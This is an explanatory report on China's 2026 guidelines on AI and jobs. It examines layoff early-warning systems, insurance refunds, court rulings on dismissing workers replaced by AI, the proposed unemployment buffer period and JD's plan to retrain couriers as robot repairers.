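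Task 17 should help officials find out why jobs are being lost. They are to run a special survey and keep tracking how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how the demand for skills is changing. Universities and research institutes are to host a group of centres for research on AI and employment, using existing resources. Under Task 18, which covers the response, officials are to draw up contingency plans, and departments are to work together on labour disputes connected with AI.

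The Chinese text in iFeng does not specify what level of warning should trigger a contingency plan. It calls for more "sensitive" warnings, which usually means more false ones. Suppose officials monitor 300 cities, of which 10 are losing many jobs to AI. A model that correctly flags eight of the 10 but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will produce about 15 false warnings, nearly twice the number of correct ones. Someone then has to investigate all 23 cities before spending money on any of them.

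Earlier in 2026, China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* noted that the country had no systematic early warning of AI's effects on employment. The employment-first plan promised an early warning system in June, but The Next Web observed that nothing the plan announced existed yet. The October guidelines add the models, the survey and the research centres, but give no date for any of them.

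### A warning system built for factory closures

The existing system took shape in 2019, when the economy was slowing. In May, the government created a national leading group on employment, chaired by a vice-premier and including senior officials from 19 ministries (Cheng, *State-level body to boost work opportunities*, 2019). On 31 July, a State Council meeting called for an early-warning mechanism for large-scale layoffs (China Daily, *System to give warning of large-scale layoffs*, 2019).

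In December the State Council set out the details in its opinions on stabilising employment (document No. 28 of 2019). Officials were to compare data from mobile phones, railways, social insurance and recruitment. Phone and rail records can show migrant workers leaving a manufacturing city earlier than usual, perhaps before anyone has registered as unemployed. In its 2019 version, Shaanxi province also planned for officials to track rural workers' movements in more than 1,200 villages, up from 120, partly to spot migrants coming home.

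These signals are poorly suited to detecting job losses in office work. An accounts assistant in Hangzhou who loses a job to software will probably stay in the city and look for another one, so the loss won't show up in railway or home-village records.

The 2019 opinions also required any department that closed or suspended a company to notify the local human resources office, and to prepare a response in advance if mass unemployment was possible. A department that orders a polluting plant to close knows the date and can find out how many people work there. But a company can usually start using AI agents without a government order, so there may be no department that knows about the job losses in advance.

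### What happens when mass layoffs come

The 2019 opinions do not define large-scale unemployment by a number of people or a percentage, so officials must decide when it is happening. Governments at county level and above are responsible for responding, under a senior local leader. If layoffs lead to protests or other group incidents, the local government must act at once to stop them from escalating, and it may take temporary measures within the law.

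Under the opinions, officials can pay unemployment benefit and temporary living allowances, create public-welfare jobs, or hire people for small rural construction projects. They can also encourage employers and staff to agree on shorter hours, job rotation or training in place of layoffs. Local governments that can afford it may keep a reserve fund for sudden mass unemployment, an option the State Council repeated in the employment-first plan.

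One of the main tools for preventing layoffs is a refund of unemployment-insurance contributions to companies that keep their staff. Under a 2018 State Council document, a company that laid off few or no workers could get back half of the previous year's contributions. For 2019 the Council added a much more generous refund for companies in temporary difficulty that were likely to recover, and later extended it to the end of 2020. By 2024, a notice from the human resources ministry and two other bodies allowed refunds of up to 30 percent for large companies and 60 percent for smaller ones.

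The table applies these rules to an imaginary large company with 1,000 insured staff, each paid 8,000 yuan a month. It assumes contributions at the 2024 notice's reduced rate of 1 percent of pay, or 960,000 yuan a year, and a local unemployment benefit of 1,500 yuan a month.

| Rule | Calculation | Refund (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund, 2018 | 50% of last year's contributions | 480,000 |
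| Temporary difficulty, 2019 | Six months' benefit × 1,000 staff | 9,000,000 |
| Large company, 2024 | Up to 30% of last year's contributions | 288,000 |

If AI allowed this company to dismiss 100 people, the company would save 9.6 million yuan a year in wages. The 2024 refund would cover the annual wages of three of them. The 2019 refund for companies in difficulty is large enough to persuade an employer not to dismiss staff, at least for a year, but a profitable company that replaces staff with AI would not qualify because it is not in temporary difficulty.

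The layoff test is also loose. In 2024 a company could receive the refund if the share of staff it laid off was no higher than the previous year's national target for the unemployment rate. At a target of 5.5 percent, the company in the example could lay off 55 people. If it stopped hiring but laid no one off, it would pass no matter how many posts it left empty.

Refunds make most sense when the jobs will be needed again. In a history of China's unemployment insurance, Fan Shiming judges that its wider use during the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic was effective, but mostly an emergency measure. After a pandemic, customers return and restaurants need their waiters again. A translation company whose software has improved may never need its old staff again, so public money would do more good paying for their training. The 2024 rules allowed companies to spend refunds on retraining,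 but also on ordinary running costs.

### Why official records do not show which jobs AI took

The surveyed unemployment rate shows how many people are looking for work but not why their last job ended. Administrative records contain a little more about the reasons. Beijing's registration form for unemployed people lists 12 specific reasons for being out of work, none of which mentions AI or technology. They include dismissal, bankruptcy of the employer and release from prison, and the form also has a space for "other".

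Adding a box to such forms would be easy, and much of the system for collecting the answers already exists. Under a draft notice from Guangdong province, employers enter the reason for each departure in the tax authorities' system, which passes it on to the social insurance and employment offices.

Employers might not tick the box honestly. A company that expects a lawsuit may prefer to call the cuts a reorganisation, as Zhang Ying pointed out. Another may blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, because automation sounds better to investors.

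Even an honest employer may have no single correct count of the jobs lost to AI. Suppose a company has 100 clerks, and its orders fall by 10 percent just as AI enables each clerk to do 25 percent more work. It now needs 72 clerks. AI alone would have reduced the number to 80, and the fall in orders alone would have reduced it to 90. If the company counts AI's effect first, AI accounts for 20 of the lost jobs and the fall in orders for eight. If it counts the fall in orders first, AI accounts for 18 and the fall in orders for 10. If a form allows only one reason per worker, the company could plausibly attribute all 28 losses to either cause.

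This affects who gets help as well as the statistics, because task 12 offers support to qualifying workers displaced by AI. A dismissed clerk may be unable to prove that AI was the cause, and a graduate who was never hired has no former employer to ask. The economist Cai Fang told China Youth Daily that it is becoming harder to tell a personal problem from an economy-wide shock. He therefore favours social protection for everyone, which would remove the need to establish the cause in each case.

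### Which indicators could help?

Officials could learn more by combining several kinds of data, since each leaves out something different.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Falling demand in particular occupations | Jobs filled without advertising, and the reason for a fall |
| Payroll contributions | Staff numbers at each company, including posts left empty | Freelancers and others without an insured job |
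| Hiring of new graduates | Hiring freezes | Losses among older workers |
| AI use by company | Whether staff numbers fell after adoption | How intensively the company uses AI |

A drop in vacancies is probably the earliest warning of job losses. The Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security monitors recruitment data from 300 cities. It found that demand for sales, administrative, finance and legal staff fell by 10 to 30 percent in the first eight months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to Zhejiang Daily. A weak economy could have caused some or all of that fall.

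Payroll contributions to social insurance show whom companies employ. Zhejiang Daily interviewed a data developer at a Shanghai securities company that plans to dismiss half of his department this year. Those cuts should appear in social insurance records within months.

The same newspaper described Wu Weibin, an actor at the Hengdian film studios who had appeared in more than 100 short dramas in two and a half years but has had no work since a production finished in February. The number of short-drama crews at Hengdian fell by at least half in the first five months of 2026, as AI-generated dramas multiplied. Actors hired for one production at a time can lose their livelihoods without any company reporting a dismissal. About 320 million people are expected to be in flexible employment this year, according to The Next Web, and the category includes much of this kind of work.

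Graduate hiring figures would show some of what layoff records miss. Cai says companies are recruiting fewer newcomers for programming jobs, while some employers are neither hiring nor firing as they wait to see what happens. But the number of graduates changes each year. If companies hire as many as before and more students graduate, a smaller share will find work even though AI has removed no openings.

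Data on AI use are the weakest of the four. A national internet survey quoted by Zhejiang Daily found that the share of industrial companies using large models or AI agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. Xinhua reported that just over 30 percent of larger manufacturers used any kind of AI at the end of 2025. The two surveys presumably define companies or adoption differently, but their results are too far apart for either to be a reliable basis for estimating job losses.

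The authorities also plan to monitor industrial electricity consumption, social insurance records and mobile payments, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Jiangsu is already extending its use of electricity and wage data. Falling electricity use is a good sign of trouble when factories close, but it can miss jobs lost to automation. A factory that replaces 200 workers with robots running through the night may use more power, and a model trained on earlier downturns could wrongly classify the increase as a sign of healthy employment.

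### The survey and the research centres

A survey can collect information that no administrative record contains. Employers could report when they first used AI for a particular task, how many people used to do that task, and how many they would have hired without AI. The last answer would be a guess, but a manager's guess about one department is more informative than a national unemployment rate.

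Later survey rounds will be compared with the first. If nearly half of industrial companies already use AI, a first survey in 2027 will be too late to observe those companies before adoption. Officials could partly fill this gap by matching the answers to several years of payroll records, which the data sharing in task 16 should make possible.

It also matters who conducts the surveys, because a local government with an AI adoption target has little reason to look hard for job losses. The National Bureau of Statistics has its own provincial survey offices, and the Jiangsu office's 2025 budget document lists labour-force surveys and special surveys on major economic issues among its duties. The office reports results independently to the national bureau, which should give it some protection from local pressure. However, local governments can also commission work from it, so its involvement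 would not guarantee independent results.

Neither the national survey nor any of the research centres appears to have been announced by early December 2026. A national pilot base opened in Chongqing on 21 November, but its purpose is to use AI in recruitment and other personnel services, according to Xinhua. It plans to build a large model and 27 datasets, of which it has built five, and its first AI agents handle tasks such as checking job advertisements. It is also testing ways to let approved organisations use public employment and social insurance data. Similar access would help researchers studying job losses from AI.

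The centres' work will be difficult, because labour economics is not yet well equipped to study AI. *人工智能时代劳动力市场理论与结构计量研究* (2025), a summary of a forum of Chinese economists by Yi Junjian and colleagues, reported that the field's existing theories and statistical methods had shown limits in dealing with AI. The United States has planned a comparable research hub in its Department of Labor, according to GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*.

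Private surveys already measure how workers feel about AI, but not whether they lose their jobs. Tencent and Fudan University questioned the same 6,691 people in two rounds. Zhuang Jiachi, a sociologist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, reports that 54.3 percent were uneasy about AI doing the core tasks of their job, while 62.0 percent feared losing out to people who use AI better. The most skilled AI users were more anxious than beginners but also more confident of adapting, so anxiety is a poor guide to who will lose a job. Following the same people over time would still be a good way for the government to find out who loses their job.

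### Will the results be published?

Task 17 does not require officials to publish the survey, and their reports to the State Council on major matters can stay private. The 2019 opinions are more explicit about controlling information, directing officials to keep the initiative in releasing it, monitor public opinion, correct misunderstandings and "stabilise expectations".

The government's record on publishing unemployment data is mixed. It stopped releasing the youth unemployment rate for several months in 2023, but it has since released the revised rate even when the figures were bad.

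There are some reasons for caution about publishing the results. Companies may answer more frankly if they know their replies will stay confidential, and an alarming forecast could lead households to spend less and employers to postpone hiring. However, the government could publish results by industry, region and age group without identifying any company. A Renmin University professor argued in China Education Daily that timely assessments and forecasts would help companies and workers recognise risks early. They can do so only if they see the results, which could also help students choose between fields such as accounting and nursing.

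Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the guidelines worked. Overall unemployment was already steady before they appeared, so another stable year would not be evidence of their effect. Outsiders would need to know whether displacement slowed more in the industries where officials urged caution than in similar industries where they did not.

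## Can a Chinese employer lawfully dismiss a worker replaced by AI?

A Chinese employer generally cannot lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI can now do the job more cheaply. Workers won the three best-known cases, in Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing. But employers have other lawful ways to end these workers' employment, and dismissal law does not help graduates who were never hired.

### What the law allows

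Employers in China can dismiss a worker only on grounds that the Labour Contract Law recognises, and the Beijing News points out that introducing AI is not one of them. A company that replaces a worker with AI therefore has to justify the dismissal on an existing ground, usually one in Article 40 or Article 41.

Article 40(3) covers individual dismissals after a "major change in objective circumstances". The change must affect the circumstances on which the contract was based and make the contract impossible to perform. The employer must then try to agree on new terms with the worker, and may dismiss the worker only if they cannot agree. It must also give 30 days' written notice or pay an extra month's wages.

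Article 41 governs layoffs of at least 20 people or at least 10 percent of the staff. It permits them for "major technological innovation", among other reasons, if the company still needs to cut jobs after changing employees' contracts. The company must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views, and report its plan to the labour authorities. Huxiu's *中国企业对AI岗位替代采取“不裁只冻”* (2026), a commentary on companies' response to the rulings, describes this last step as a strict approval, but the law requires only a report.

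Neither article lets an employer dismiss certain workers, such as pregnant women and long-serving staff close to retirement. Workers dismissed under either article receive severance of one month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners. If the dismissal is unlawful, the employer owes twice that amount. The worker can ask for the job back instead, but will get only the money if the contract can no longer be carried out.

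The table shows what an employer would owe someone who earned 10,000 yuan a month and had worked there for six years.

| Type of dismissal | Amount owed (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Lawful, with 30 days' notice | 60,000 |
| Lawful, with a month's pay in place of notice | 70,000 |
| Unlawful | 120,000 |

An employer that has already paid the ordinary severance owes only the difference. Here that is 60,000 yuan, or six months' wages, which a company that replaced this worker with very cheap software would recover in about half a year. The doubled payment helps the worker, but it may not deter an employer that expects to save the salary for years.

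### The Hangzhou case

Zhou worked for a financial company in Hangzhou, which moved him to a new technology subsidiary in November 2022, according to Zhejiang Daily. He earned 25,000 yuan a month as a quality-inspection supervisor, checking and correcting an AI model's answers to users. About two years later, the company decided that AI could do the checking. It offered him an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan, a pay cut of 40 percent. Zhou, who was 35 and had a mortgage and a young child, refused. In January 2025 the company dismissed him, citing a major change in objective circumstances.

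Accounts differ on when Zhou learned that AI was the reason. Zhejiang Daily presents AI as the company's explanation for the demotion, whereas Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that he found out only during arbitration, which normally comes before a labour lawsuit in China. Zhou won the arbitration. The company then sued and lost in the Yuhang District Court, and lost its appeal in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court.

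Zhou was awarded 261,695 yuan, according to *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (新闻日日睇, 2026). Doubled severance for just over two years' service would be only five months' pay, or 125,000 yuan. The courts presumably also counted his earlier years with the parent company, as Chinese rules allow when an employer moves a worker to another firm. The award may also have come on top of severance that the company had already offered. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reports that Zhou sought higher compensation in arbitration, and Information Age's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* describes the award as extra.

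The appeal court ruled in April 2026, according to Zhejiang Daily. Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees* dates the ruling to 28 April. That may be the day the court published the case, since it appeared in a set of "typical cases" at the end of the month. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers* (2026) reported the ruling on 30 April. The May dates in other accounts come from later news coverage, including Pak's report on 2 May.

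### Why the court rejected the company's argument

The Hangzhou decision can be set out in five steps:

1. Article 40(3) applies only to objective changes, which are those outside the employer's control.
2. Adopting AI to save money is a decision that the employer makes for itself.
3. Adopting AI is therefore not an objective change, even if it transforms the work.
4. The contract had not become impossible to perform, because the company was not shrinking or in difficulty.
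5. A post with a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

The first three steps are enough to decide the case. If adopting AI is not an objective change, a better offer would not have made the dismissal lawful, although Zhou might have accepted it and never sued.

The second step is the most important, but its distinction is less clear than it looks. According to Sixth Tone, Judge Shi Guoqiang contrasted AI's cost advantage with factors that might count as objective, such as business cuts, poor management and the need to reduce losses. But managers have some control over all of these. The court seems to have distinguished companies that cut jobs because they are in trouble from those that cut jobs to earn more. Shi's comment to Zhejiang Daily that capital and employees should share the gains from technology fits this reading. That is a reasonable view of fairness, but it does not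 obviously follow from the words "objective circumstances".

The Beijing arbitrators considered competition and still treated the change to AI as voluntary. Their decision weakens another possible objection, that a company had to adopt AI because competitors with lower costs would otherwise have driven it out of business.

### A whole department replaced in Beijing

The Beijing case involved a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand since July 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In early 2024 his employer switched to AI-led automated collection and closed his department, and it dismissed him at the end of that year. An arbitration commission found the dismissal unlawful, and Beijing's human resources bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 as one of its typical arbitration cases for the year.

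Because Liu's job had disappeared completely, the decision supports a broader principle than it would have if the company had still needed the same work done. An employer that chose to switch to AI cannot rely on Article 40(3), even when AI has made a whole department unnecessary.

The arbitrators used local guidance that Beijing's High People's Court and arbitration commission had issued jointly. According to Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇* (2025), the guidance defines an objective change as one that neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, and that makes the main terms impossible to carry out or so costly that continuing would be plainly unfair. Its examples are natural disasters and changes in law or policy that force a company to move, stop production or make something else. The commission decided that introducing AI to keep up with the market was foreseeable and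 within the company's control.

The commission's point about foreseeability is doubtful if the relevant contract dates from 2009, when few mapping companies would have expected AI to take over data collection. The later date might matter if the company had since renewed the contract. The commission's point about control is stronger, because the company decided when to make the change and could have planned retraining or transfers before closing the department.

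### When could AI count as an objective change?

The Guangzhou case concerned a graphic designer surnamed Wei, who had worked for a technology company for more than three years. The company abolished his post in a reorganisation and created new ones, including "full-service designer". It argued that AI could do his old job, and paid him a little over 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of notice. The Nansha District Court ordered the company to pay about 35,000 yuan more, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the order. The court made the case public in June 2026. Sixth Tone reports a 2024 ruling about a Guangzhou designer replaced by Midjourney and other AI tools, which may be the same case.

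In Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！* (2026), Judge Chen Shiyuan did not rule out treating replacement by AI as an objective change. She said it depends on whether replacement in a particular industry and job has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. The original job must also have disappeared permanently, with no realistic way to continue the contract through training or a transfer.

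The company failed this test partly because it said in its defence that it had offered Wei the post of full-service designer, which showed that it still needed people with design skills. But it could not prove the offer, and could document only talks about severance. It also did not show that it had trained him or looked properly for another suitable job. Chen added that an employer must discuss changing the contract even when there has been a genuine objective change.

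Employers may be frustrated that they must offer the worker something to meet their duty to negotiate, yet offering similar work suggests that the worker's old skills are still useful. A company can avoid this problem by making a serious offer that the worker accepts, which is presumably the outcome the court wanted.

Chen's definition of objective circumstances is also broader than Beijing's. It covers company relocations, mergers and asset transfers, even when no change in law or policy caused them. Managers often choose to make these changes, so a company in Guangzhou could reasonably ask why moving a factory might count when installing AI does not. Chen answered that the event must come from outside the company's control, which would rule out many voluntary relocations too.

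### A possible route through Article 41

Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, makes an argument that does not depend on how much choice the employer had. He points out that the Labour Contract Law separates "objective circumstances" in Article 40 from "objective economic circumstances" in Article 41, and that major technological innovation appears only in the second group. He therefore concludes in Workers' Daily's *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？* (2026) that replacing workers with AI may be a reason for mass layoffs but does not meet the test for individual dismissal.

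Shen's argument is the most convincing one against using Article 40(3), because it relies on the structure of the law and explains why the drafters mentioned technology in one place and not the other. The definition Chen cited supports it, since it excludes situations covered by the rules on economic layoffs. But Shen's argument also shows that headlines about the rulings can be too broad. The title of Zhang Yushuo's *Beijing Labor Arbitration Case Declares AI-Driven Layoffs to Be Illegal* (2025) suggests a general ban, although the case concerned one individual dismissal and the law allows technological innovation as a reason for larger cuts.

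Under Shen's reading, the law could, oddly, make it easier to dismiss a larger group of workers because of AI than a smaller one. A company with 150 employees can use Article 41 only if it cuts at least 15 people, so the article would be available if it replaced 15 people with AI but not if it replaced six.

This makes some sense because larger layoffs have to go through a collective process, in which staff can question the plan and the authorities learn about it in advance. Employers also have to give priority to keeping certain workers, including sole earners in households with children or elderly people to support. An individual dismissed under Article 40(3) has none of these protections.

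Few companies have used Article 41 for AI-related layoffs. Yu Yue, a lawyer in Beijing, told Workers' Daily that the standards are unclear, the procedure is strict and the costs are high. Judges have not settled how large a technological change must be to count as "major". Building an automated warehouse gives a company a good case, but subscribing to a chatbot may not.

### How far the protection reaches

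The Hangzhou decision does not bind other courts as a precedent would in England or the United States, although Caixin called it a significant precedent. Chinese courts publish typical cases to show how they think similar disputes should be decided. The Supreme People's Court also issues "guiding cases", which lower courts are supposed to consult, but the Hangzhou and Guangzhou decisions are not among them. A court in another province could follow Chen's more flexible test or interpret "objective" differently.

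The three cases are also poor evidence of how often workers win, since the authorities chose to publicise them. Zhejiang Daily found only 12 disputes about AI replacement in China's online database of judgments. Hangzhou alone handled 12,359 labour dispute cases of all kinds in 2025, up almost 62 percent in a year, according to a court white paper cited by Sixth Tone. The database is incomplete, and many disputes end in settlement or arbitration, so the true number of AI disputes is probably much higher. Still, very few workers have yet taken such a dispute to court.

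Employers can also end a job without relying on AI as the reason. They can negotiate a departure or, usually, let a first fixed-term contract expire if they pay ordinary severance. They can also dismiss someone who still cannot do the job after training or a transfer.

The courts ask whether a job has disappeared, but this test is little help in Zhang Ying's example of three people doing the work of ten. Suppose AI makes this possible at a company with 200 staff. Over a year, two of the other seven resign, two reach the end of their contracts, two accept severance by agreement, and the company dismisses one for poor performance. Only the dismissal is disputed, and the judge would consider that worker's performance. All seven departures could be lawful, even though AI is why the company needs seven fewer people.

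If the company instead dismissed all seven workers under Article 40(3), the workers would have a strong case, because the work still exists and the company chose to do it with fewer people. The law is therefore weak mainly because it reviews dismissals one at a time and does not review most other departures.

Even a worker who wins may not recover financially. Zhou's dispute took about 15 months from dismissal to the appeal ruling, and Zhang writes that he was unable to find comparable work for more than a year. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that many technology companies consider 35 too old. In the same article, the labour scholar Eli Friedman said that the Chinese state lacks the capacity, and perhaps the interest, to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, considered the laws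 very protective. These views are compatible, because a strong right to compensation helps little if a worker cannot afford to spend a year pursuing it.

### Do the rulings penalise honest employers?

The three cases give some support to Zhang's view that openly blaming AI weakens an employer's position in court, because all three employers cited AI at some stage and lost.

But two of the cases also show that giving a reason other than AI offers an employer limited protection. If Sixth Tone is right, the Hangzhou company did not mention AI to Zhou until arbitration, and it still lost. In Guangzhou, the company had carried out a real reorganisation, abolishing one post and creating others. The court treated the reorganisation as another business choice and found the dismissal unlawful.

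Falsely claiming poor performance is also risky, because the employer has to prove its reason for a dismissal. A worker with years of good reviews can use them as evidence. This makes the tactic harder than Zhang implies, especially if the company has just installed software that does the worker's job.

An employer can also lawfully tell the worker that AI has reduced the work, offer a comparable job with training, and negotiate severance if the worker would rather leave. The courts have objected to employers ending contracts unilaterally, and none of the three decisions penalises a company for admitting that it uses AI.

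Zhang's criticism is more persuasive when the employer does not need to give a reason. A company faces little legal risk if it lets contracts expire or leaves vacancies unfilled, but it invites lawsuits if it announces AI-related dismissals. The rulings therefore give companies a reason to cut jobs quietly, even if they do little to help companies that lie about their reasons for dismissing workers.

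The Huxiu commentary goes further and argues that the rulings push companies to freeze hiring instead of laying people off. It describes employers who respond to a vacancy by asking the remaining team to manage with AI for three months before deciding whether to recruit. This is plausible, but the timing and evidence from other countries suggest that the rulings explain at most a small part of the hiring freezes. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI had already fallen sharply in 2025, before the Beijing and Hangzhou cases became public. Huxiu also cites a Fortune report that 66 percent of chief executives at listed US companies planned to freeze or cut hiring in 2026, even though dismissing people is much easier there. Dismissal was costly in China long before these cases, and that cost may have added to a fall in hiring that AI and weak demand would have caused anyway.

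### Did the rulings influence the guidelines?

The cases and the guidelines may be connected, given their timing. Beijing published Liu's case in December 2025, a month before the human resources ministry announced that it was drafting a document on AI and jobs. The Hangzhou and Guangzhou cases followed in April and June 2026, and the General Office signed the guidelines in October.

The Chinese text of the guidelines published by iFeng does not mention any of the three cases, the Labour Contract Law or the grounds for dismissal. Task 13 calls for research on protecting workers who work alongside AI, and under task 18, departments are to cooperate on labour disputes connected with AI. Neither task addresses whether AI can justify ending a contract, so the General Office left the courts' position on that question unchanged.

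Most of the links drawn between the court rulings and the guidelines come from commentators. Geopolitechs discussed the Beijing case in January as part of the background to the ministry's planned document. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, related the Hangzhou ruling to the authorities' wish for stability. After the guidelines appeared, Zhang wrote that the courts had responded to the problem first. These are reasonable interpretations of the political setting, but none of the commentators cites evidence that the drafters used the rulings or that officials told the judges how to decide.

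The judges and arbitrators recommended training and internal transfers before dismissal, which resembles the support for changing jobs that task 6 encourages alongside the buffer period. Both could have drawn on earlier policy, such as the AI Plus opinions of August 2025, which called for more training in AI skills. Task 6 is optional for companies, but a company that dismisses a worker without trying to renegotiate the contract fails a condition of Article 40(3).

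The guidelines could still affect how courts judge foreseeability in future cases. The State Council's secretariat has publicly warned that AI may displace workers on a large scale, so an employer that signs a contract after October 2026 will find it harder to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen such displacement.

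## What are employers asked to do before AI displaces workers?

In the last sentence of task 6, which covers the period before dismissal, the General Office encourages companies to explore an unemployment buffer period (失业缓冲期), to give affected workers advance notice when introducing AI on a large scale, and to help those workers change jobs.

Economic Daily, a state newspaper, reported on 9 November that the term "buffer period" had never before appeared in a national policy document. Jiangsu had already listed a buffer period among the ideas in its September measures.

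### What the General Office left open

Only a comma joins the two halves of the Chinese sentence in iFeng, so notice and help with changing jobs may be what the buffer period consists of, or they may be additional steps alongside it. The word "unemployment" also leaves unclear whether the period starts before or after people lose their jobs.

"In advance" is equally vague. A commentary by the Shanghai outlet Knews describes companies telling staff before deploying AI widely. The General Office wrote "in the course of" (过程中) large-scale adoption, so a company could begin the roll-out before warning people, as long as their own jobs had not yet gone. The warning could come several months later under this reading, enough time to complete a training course.

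The sentence refers to "affected workers", which is broader than a company's own employees. Read literally, it includes outsourced staff, whom technology and entertainment companies began cutting in March 2026, according to the Huxiu commentary on hiring freezes. It would also include couriers without labour contracts. JD.com has signed formal contracts with all 150,000 of its full-time food-delivery riders, according to 观察者网's *刘强东：未来不需要快递员，将送70万快递员学修机器人* (2026), but many platform workers in China have no such contract. A company that designs its own scheme will probably cover only the people on its payroll, since nobody requires it to do more.

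Local governments or companies will have to decide how long the buffer period lasts, how much workers are paid, and what happens to an employer that breaks its promise. No province or company appears to have published such terms between October and early December 2026. The Beijing News therefore warns against treating the buffer period as a benefit workers already have.

### How it differs from the notice the law requires

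The Labour Contract Law requires 30 days' notice, but this usually comes after a company has decided which jobs to cut. An employer can also replace individual notice with an extra month's pay, which leaves the worker with no warning. Notice under the guidelines could come earlier, while managers can still change their plans or train people for other work.

Even after a generous buffer period, such as six months on pay, a company that dismisses someone because AI is cheaper still needs a ground that the law recognises. A well-run buffer period would help the company prove that it had tried training and transfers, but not that the job had permanently disappeared. Zhang Ying advises companies to record the expected effect on jobs when an AI project begins, and to keep evidence that any training took place.

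The buffer period may be most useful in negotiated departures, where a worker agrees to leave in return for paid time and help. The law already allows such agreements, so companies can offer them without waiting for detailed rules.

### One worker under three arrangements

In this example, a customer-service worker earns 8,000 yuan a month and has been with her company for nearly five years, which counts as five years for severance. She needs five months from the day she learns she will be dismissed to find a similar job elsewhere. The company has a lawful ground for dismissing her (AI alone would not usually be one), and local unemployment benefit is 1,500 yuan a month.

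The table compares the legal minimum with a four-month paid period, and with the same period plus a 6,000-yuan course and a new post at her old pay. It leaves out social insurance contributions.

| | 30 days' notice | Four paid months | Four paid months, training and a new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages until she leaves or moves (yuan) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Training (yuan) | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
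| Severance (yuan) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| **Total paid by the company (yuan)** | **48,000** | **72,000** | **38,000** |
| Benefit paid by the unemployment insurance fund (yuan) | 6,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Wages she loses, after benefit (yuan) | 26,000 | 6,500 | 0 |

If AI has taken over her work after the first month, the longer paid period costs the company 24,000 yuan more than the legal minimum. Of that, she gains 19,500 yuan and the insurance fund gains 4,500 yuan. Paid time therefore shifts the cost of the transition to the company, and reduces that cost only if she finds a job sooner as a result.

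Retraining her is the cheapest of the three options for the company because it avoids severance, but only if the company needs someone in the new post. If it invents a job for her, within five months her wages will use up the 40,000 yuan it saved on severance. It may also owe her severance if it lets her go later.

The company could instead warn her early, which costs much less than extra pay. If it knows in January that AI will take over her work at the end of April, it can tell her in January. She gets four months' warning, and the company pays only for work it needs anyway. Its main risk is that she leaves before the AI is ready.

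### The translator and the customer-service worker

Guo, the subtitle translator from Guangdong, negotiated one month to keep working while she looked for another job, according to the Beijing News. That is no longer than the notice the law requires for an individual dismissal. Given the Guangzhou ruling on the graphic designer, she might have had a claim for compensation if she had refused to leave. A worker who does not know about such a possible claim is in a weak position to negotiate a voluntary buffer period, which depends heavily on bargaining.

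Yuchen, the JD customer-service worker, got something closer to what the table's last column describes, because JD needed people to update its chatbot's content and to set up and adjust AI agents. The most obvious new job for Guo was checking translations, but her employer had automated that too.

Liang Zheng, who directs an AI governance centre at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that training workers while introducing AI helps them stay with their employer. Yang Fuwei, a law professor at Southwest University, warned that companies must not use transfers to other posts as a disguised way of forcing people to resign. A transfer can have that effect when the new post pays much less, as with the Hangzhou company's offer of a post at 40 percent less pay.

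### JD's plan for 700,000 workers

JD has the most ambitious plan for workers whom machines may replace. On 21 June 2026 its chairman, Liu Qiangdong, told a forum of business leaders that robots would one day make all deliveries. Under what he called the Nirvana plan, JD would send its 700,000 couriers and other front-line workers back to school in batches to learn to maintain and repair robots. He reasoned that machines always break down and people have to fix them.

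JD has signed agreements with more than 120 vocational schools and set up over 80 practical training bases, according to Workers' Daily. The newspaper noted in July that the company had not disclosed how long the training would last, how it would certify trainees, or what it would pay them during the training.

The first course began in June. 凤凰网科技's *京东快递员转型机器人维修 未来5年将创造超10万个相关岗位* (2026), citing JD's logistics arm, reports that dozens of couriers, warehouse workers and quality inspectors took several weeks away from their jobs to attend. Those who completed it and were certified have started work as robot-repair engineers. So far this is a much smaller shift than in customer service, where JD says it has moved several thousand people to other jobs.

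Classroom space may not be the main obstacle. Training 700,000 people over five years would mean 140,000 a year, or fewer than 1,200 at each school. The cost is high but perhaps manageable. JD's service arm is spending 200 million yuan this year to broaden the skills of more than 10,000 engineers, or less than 20,000 yuan each. At 20,000 yuan each, training all 700,000 people would cost 14 billion yuan (about 2 billion US dollars), plus wages during training. By comparison, JD has promised 22 billion yuan over five years for workers' housing.

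Finding enough repair jobs will be much harder. Zhang Ying writes, without citing a source, that robot maintenance is expected to absorb only about 10,000 people. The closest figure from JD is its target of recruiting more than 10,000 robot-repair staff over three years, on top of the several thousand it already has. Some of those recruits may come from outside the company.

In August JD gave a far larger figure, forecasting more than 100,000 robot-repair jobs within five years. However, many of these jobs may be abroad, because the forecast is for a repair network covering more than 100 countries (Cheng Zijiao, 2026, *未来5年，京东将创造超10万个机器人维修工程师就业岗位*).

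| JD's figure | Period | Share of 700,000 workers, if they filled every post |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 recruits | Three years | About 1 in 70 |
| More than 100,000 jobs, in over 100 countries | Five years | About 1 in 7 |

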